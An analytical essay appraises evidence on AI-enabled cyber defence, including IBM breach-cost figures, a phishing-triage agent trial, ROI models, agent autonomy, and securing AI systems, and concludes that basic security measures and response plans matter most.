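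Spending on too many security products can even do harm. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*, a close reading of IBM's 2026 study of data breaches, reports that complex security systems were associated with breach costs about $208,000 above the average. A board that buys ten new tools in response to BCG's report could make its SOC harder to run.

### Does AI-enabled defence work?

The best-known figures come from IBM's study. Companies that used AI and automation extensively in security, 36% of the sample, averaged $4.00 million in costs per breach and 215 days to find and contain it. Companies that used none averaged $5.93 million and 280 days, which is $1.93 million and 65 days more.

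IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) attributes this difference to the tools, describing them as "delivering an average savings of USD 1.93 million per breach". Underhill (2026) also wrote in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* that companies using them "reduced breach costs". But as Emerging Europe points out, the study didn't account for how good each company's security was in other ways. A company with skilled staff, tested backups and a complete list of its computers is more likely to buy AI tools, and would recover faster even without them.

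A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose AI has no effect on what a breach costs, and a breach costs $3.4 million at a well-run company and $6.6 million at a badly run one. If 80% of the extensive AI users are well run, their average breach costs $4.04 million. If only 20% of the companies without AI are well run, their average breach costs $5.96 million. The gap is $1.92 million, almost exactly what IBM found.

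The study also includes only companies that had suffered a breach, so it can't show whether AI prevents breaches. The researchers estimated costs from interviews, not financial records, and IBM sells security automation. The figures would look much the same whether the benefit from AI was large or small.

A randomised trial avoids the main problem, because chance decides who gets the tool. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft AI agent that sorts the suspicious emails employees report. The 167 professional analysts in the trial each judged 25 emails, some with the agent's verdicts and explanations and some without help.

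Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes that the agent closes every email it considers safe and people read only the rest. This accounted for 83% of the gain. The figure also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 real emails in the trial. When Bono assumed a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails, the gain fell to 3.1 times.

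Bono tested what happens when the agent is wrong by giving some malicious emails a false "safe" verdict with a plausible explanation. Analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of these emails, while analysts working without the agent missed 17%. If the agent wrongly cleared the timber merchant's invoice, the cabinet company could expect a person checking the agent's decision to miss the fraud almost half the time.

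Other studies found smaller benefits or measured them less reliably. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review of the research, describes an earlier Microsoft trial in which 149 novices worked about 26% faster with an AI assistant. It also covers a ten-month study of 45 analysts in a working SOC. They most often asked a language model to explain commands, and only some of them kept using it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a university's SOC, but the researchers built the assistant themselves and compared its speed with the analysts' guesses about how long the work used to take.

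A tool that saves analysts time may still lose money. Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, modelled a security operations centre that uses language models to analyse alerts. They counted the analysts' time saved, then subtracted the cost of running the model, checking its answers and redoing work it got wrong. Because many of these quantities are uncertain, they repeated the calculation many times with different values. Most of the arrangements they examined lost money, and only very accurate models with low upfront costs were profitable.

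That result is less discouraging than it sounds, because Casoria and colleagues assumed the quality of the finished work stayed the same. Their model therefore leaves out the main reason to buy such a tool, which is to stop breaches that people would miss or notice too late. If AI prevented one $5 million breach in ten years, it would be worth an average of $500,000 a year, even if it saved analysts no time.

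### "Meet autonomy with autonomy"

BCG's slogan is a response to the speed of attacks. The fastest intruder CrowdStrike recorded in 2025 moved to a second machine in 27 seconds, and nobody can read an alert, understand it and disconnect a computer that quickly. If defence has to happen within seconds, software must be able to act without waiting for human approval.

In PwC's survey, only 22% of leaders would let AI agents carry out defensive actions entirely without human approval. Another 38% would permit partial autonomy, and 36% wanted people to lead, with AI supporting them. More than half named the technology's reliability and maturity among their top three obstacles.

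BCG's own material also suggests that the slogan was premature. In December 2025, Lyon called meeting autonomy with autonomy the "only winning strategy", but BCG's August 2026 slides put a fully autonomous SOC "at least 3–5 years away", or August 2029 at the soonest. That estimate may be too cautious, because AI is improving quickly and BCG surveyed CISOs in March, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. A company can also let AI handle some tasks alone long before it could hand over the whole SOC.

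The risk of handing tasks to software depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the cabinet company's software locks any account that an intruder seems to have taken over, and each working day it wrongly locks one in every thousand accounts. With 2,000 employees, that is two mistakes a day, or about 500 a year. If intruders take over two accounts a year, more than 99% of the locks will be mistakes.

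This may still be worthwhile. If it takes 20 minutes to unlock an account, 500 mistakes would take up about 170 hours of work a year, far less than a ransomware attack would. But if the software could also shut down the server that sends cutting plans to the saws, a single mistake might stop the factory for a day. An attacker who knew the rule could also trigger the shutdown.

The leaders PwC surveyed seem to agree, since 47% were comfortable with agents quarantining or deleting phishing emails on their own. For actions that have to be right every time, PwC recommends a check that the agent cannot influence, such as a review or validation by another system. Bono's trial suggests that human review protects better against false alarms than against false "safe" verdicts. Seeing the agent's verdict made analysts much more likely to accept a false "safe" verdict, but not clearly more likely to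 accept a false alarm. Anyone who reviews emails the agent has cleared should therefore probably judge them before seeing its verdict.

Companies will nevertheless be under pressure to remove the reviewer. Casoria and colleagues calculated how much a company could invest upfront in the most accurate models and still be confident of a profit. Full autonomy raised that limit from about 10% of the SOC's normal operating costs to 80–90%. Most of the financial benefit comes from removing human review, so the financial case for AI-enabled defence is strongest where mistakes are hardest to catch.

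### Securing AI systems

BCG's third recommendation is to protect a company's models, the data they learn from, the interfaces where people type requests, and the tools agents can use. The cabinet company would limit which records its chatbot can open, so that even a cleverly worded request could not get another customer's address.

IBM's figures suggest that access limits matter. About 21% of the breached organisations reported a security incident involving an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. Across the whole sample, 40% used such controls. If the 92% and 40% figures refer to the same kind of control, about 4% of organisations with controls (10 of 241) reported an AI-related incident, compared with about 32% of those without (116 of 361).

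The difference is striking, but companies may be quicker to call their controls inadequate after an incident than before one. Companies that limit access to AI probably also have better security in general. The causes do support the advice, because many were ordinary weaknesses that companies know how to fix. In IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), the two most common causes were compromised software connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (also 27%).

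BCG made a similar comparison in August 2026. It asked 70 respondents about ten measures for securing AI systems, such as monitoring agents or detecting requests designed to mislead a model. It compared the 18 respondents who had at least seven measures with the 26 who had three or fewer. BCG wrote that companies with more of these measures were "far less likely" to report significant harm.

The percentages on the slide don't quite match the group sizes. No whole number of people out of 18 rounds to 24%, 29% or 18%, but 4, 5 and 3 out of 17 do, so one person in that group probably skipped the question. In the other group, 46% fits 12 of 26, 36% fits 9 of 25, and 30% fits 7 of 23. The table uses these reconstructed counts and assumes the slide lists the results in the same order as the threats. The last column shows how many fewer companies in the second group would have reported harm if it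 had matched the first group's rate.

| Significant harm from | Seven or more measures | Three or fewer | Difference in companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers exploiting AI vulnerabilities | 24% (4 of 17) | 46% (12 of 26) | About 6 |
| Data leakage to AI tools | 29% (5 of 17) | 36% (9 of 25) | About 2 |
| Shadow AI | 18% (3 of 17) | 30% (7 of 23) | About 3 |

Even the largest difference rests on about six companies. If the measures had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in five. BCG also left out the 26 or so respondents with four to six measures. Including them would have strengthened BCG's case if harm fell steadily as companies added measures.

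The advice may still be sound. For example, a company that gives a chatbot access to its customer records should control what the chatbot can reveal. But BCG's comparison can't show how much protection the measures provide, or whether a company with three of them should pay for four more.

### Several vendors or fewer?

BCG's last recommendation is a "diverse multi-vendor architecture". If the cabinet company buys its email filter, antivirus software and backups from one supplier, a flaw in that supplier's systems could disable all three at once. A company with several suppliers can also replace one product when a better one appears, which is useful while AI tools are changing quickly.

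Most CISOs have done the opposite, consolidating their vendors in 18 of 24 product categories, and BCG itself wrote in August 2026 that buyers had "a clear preference for fewer vendors". Companies with mature security mainly wanted to reduce complexity, and less mature ones to save money. A small security team can learn two systems well but not ten, and an alert in one product may make sense only alongside a login recorded in another.

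Using more suppliers also gives attackers more ways into a company. In Verizon's 2026 study, 48% of breaches involved a third party such as a supplier, up from 30% a year earlier, according to TechTarget. The figure covers every kind of supplier, so it doesn't show that security vendors are especially risky, but each security product needs access to the company's systems.

The recommendation and the finding conflict less than they seem to. A company can consolidate within a category, for example by cutting three email filters to one, and still buy its backups from another vendor. The Five Eyes agencies advise companies not to depend on "a single solution or technology", which is a reason to have several layers of defence but not several products in each layer.

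BCG's more recent advice is easier to follow. *How CEOs Should Manage Escalating Cybersecurity Risks in the Age of AI* (Lyon, Lukic and Asen, 2026) still warns against relying too much on one vendor, but also recommends exit plans for replacing a critical supplier or working without it. For the cabinet company, two or three suppliers and a tested exit plan would probably be better than many tools that nobody has time to watch.

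### The case for basic measures

Many security specialists would instead start with patching and stronger login checks, because they think AI lets attackers try the same kinds of weakness faster and more often. An AI agent can't use a flaw that the company has already patched, and a stolen password isn't enough if logging in also requires something the attacker can't steal or imitate. Both measures work even if nobody realises that AI is involved.

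Ordinary measures could have interrupted every step of the attack on the cabinet company, including the step that used AI.

| What the attacker did | Basic measure |
|---|---|
| Collected Anna's password on a fake login page | A physical security key, which doesn't work on a fake page |
| Persuaded the help desk to send her codes to a new phone | Calling Anna back on the number in her personnel file |
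| Moved from her computer to the server | A separate network that her computer can't reach |
| Used a flaw announced two weeks earlier | Installing the patch within five days |
| Locked the data and demanded payment | A backup that the attacker can't reach |

A deepfake payment request is a harder test, because the deception depends on AI. Suppose Anna joins a video call in which the finance director tells her to send $400,000 to a new supplier by noon. The face and voice are perfect. A deepfake detector might flag the call, but the next generation of fakes may get past it.

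The company can defend against this fraud without determining whether the face is real. It could require Anna to phone the finance director on a number it already has, require a second person to approve any payment to a new account, and hold the first payment for a day. These steps would slightly delay a real finance director's request but give a fraudster several more checks to defeat.

These rules have to be strict. At Arup every colleague on the call was fake, so approval from somebody else in the meeting would have been worthless. The second approver has to be outside the call and check the request independently. The rule also has to apply to the chief executive, since a fraudster will imitate whoever can demand an exception. Arup's employee checked with head office only after paying. Checking before the first transfer would probably have saved the money.

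Governments broadly support this view. The Five Eyes agencies list five practical actions: reduce the number of systems that outsiders can reach, patch faster, deal with outdated systems, strengthen access controls and prepare for incidents. They also want companies to use AI in defence, but warn that success "will not come from having the most tools". *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre with its British, Canadian and Australian counterparts, explains how to use AI in every part of a company's defence but concludes that "strong cyber security fundamentals remain most important".

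Breach data suggest the same. According to TechTarget, Verizon often traced breaches involving third parties to missing multifactor authentication, unchanged passwords, or accounts with more access than they needed. In IBM's study, breaches cost about $226,000 less than average at companies that managed accounts and access carefully, and about $213,000 less at those that used encryption. These are also correlations. The differences are much smaller than the $1.93 million for AI, but that figure compares extensive users with companies that used no AI, not with the average, so we can't tell from these figures which measure works better.

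The argument's weakness is that companies have heard it for years and still struggle to act on it. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the Five Eyes recommendations match what experts "have been saying for decades". The clearest example is patching, where companies fell further behind in 2025. Basic measures also can't fix a flaw that only the attacker knows about, although separate networks and good backups limit the damage.

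AI may therefore be most useful for doing the basics faster. It could find the machines that lack a patch, work out which of them an attacker could reach, and test whether the patch breaks anything. IBM found that about half of breached organisations used AI agents to detect and contain threats, but only 18% used them to manage vulnerabilities. If exploited flaws are now the most common way for attackers to get in, many companies are using their agents for the wrong task. BCG's press release gave good advice in recommending AI "where it changes the risk curve fastest", but it didn't specify where that was.

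### How BCG's advice changed in 2026

By May 2026, BCG was putting much less emphasis on tools. It wrote in the article behind its weekly brief that "the problem is not technical" and that even the best tools "can't fix unclear ownership or clumsy handoffs". It advised companies to define who does what and how work passes between teams before automating it. BCG repeated in the brief that AI cannot fix broken processes.

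At the cabinet company, the security team may find the flaw in the server, but the IT department installs patches and the factory manager decides when the server can stop. An AI tool that finds the flaw in a minute saves little time if the factory manager then takes two weeks to answer the request. Under BCG's new advice, the company would agree in advance how long each step may take and who decides if the teams disagree.

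On 14 August, Lyon and colleagues went further, telling chief executives to identify the company's "crown jewels", the assets whose loss would threaten its existence, and to "plan for prevention to fail". They said the company should keep backups that attackers can't alter, write a plan for who decides what in a crisis, and rehearse it several times a year with the chief executive taking part. It should also set targets for how quickly it detects an attack and recovers. They say leading companies now measure these times in minutes, whereas the average breach in IBM's study took 247 days to find and contain.

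BCG recommends five actions to chief executives, which include securing AI systems but not using AI for defence. It hadn't abandoned the idea, since it told CISOs the same month to keep adding AI-enabled products. But eight months after calling autonomy the only winning strategy, Lyon was advising chief executives to start with "foundational cybersecurity hygiene".

This advice is closer to that of the government agencies, and it suits a time when nobody can promise to keep intruders out. Yet in PwC's survey, only 39% of security, risk and operations leaders had fully formalised plans for keeping the business running through a cyberattack. With a safe backup and a rehearsed plan, the cabinet company could restore its designs and restart the saws without paying, but the attacker would still have the customer files.
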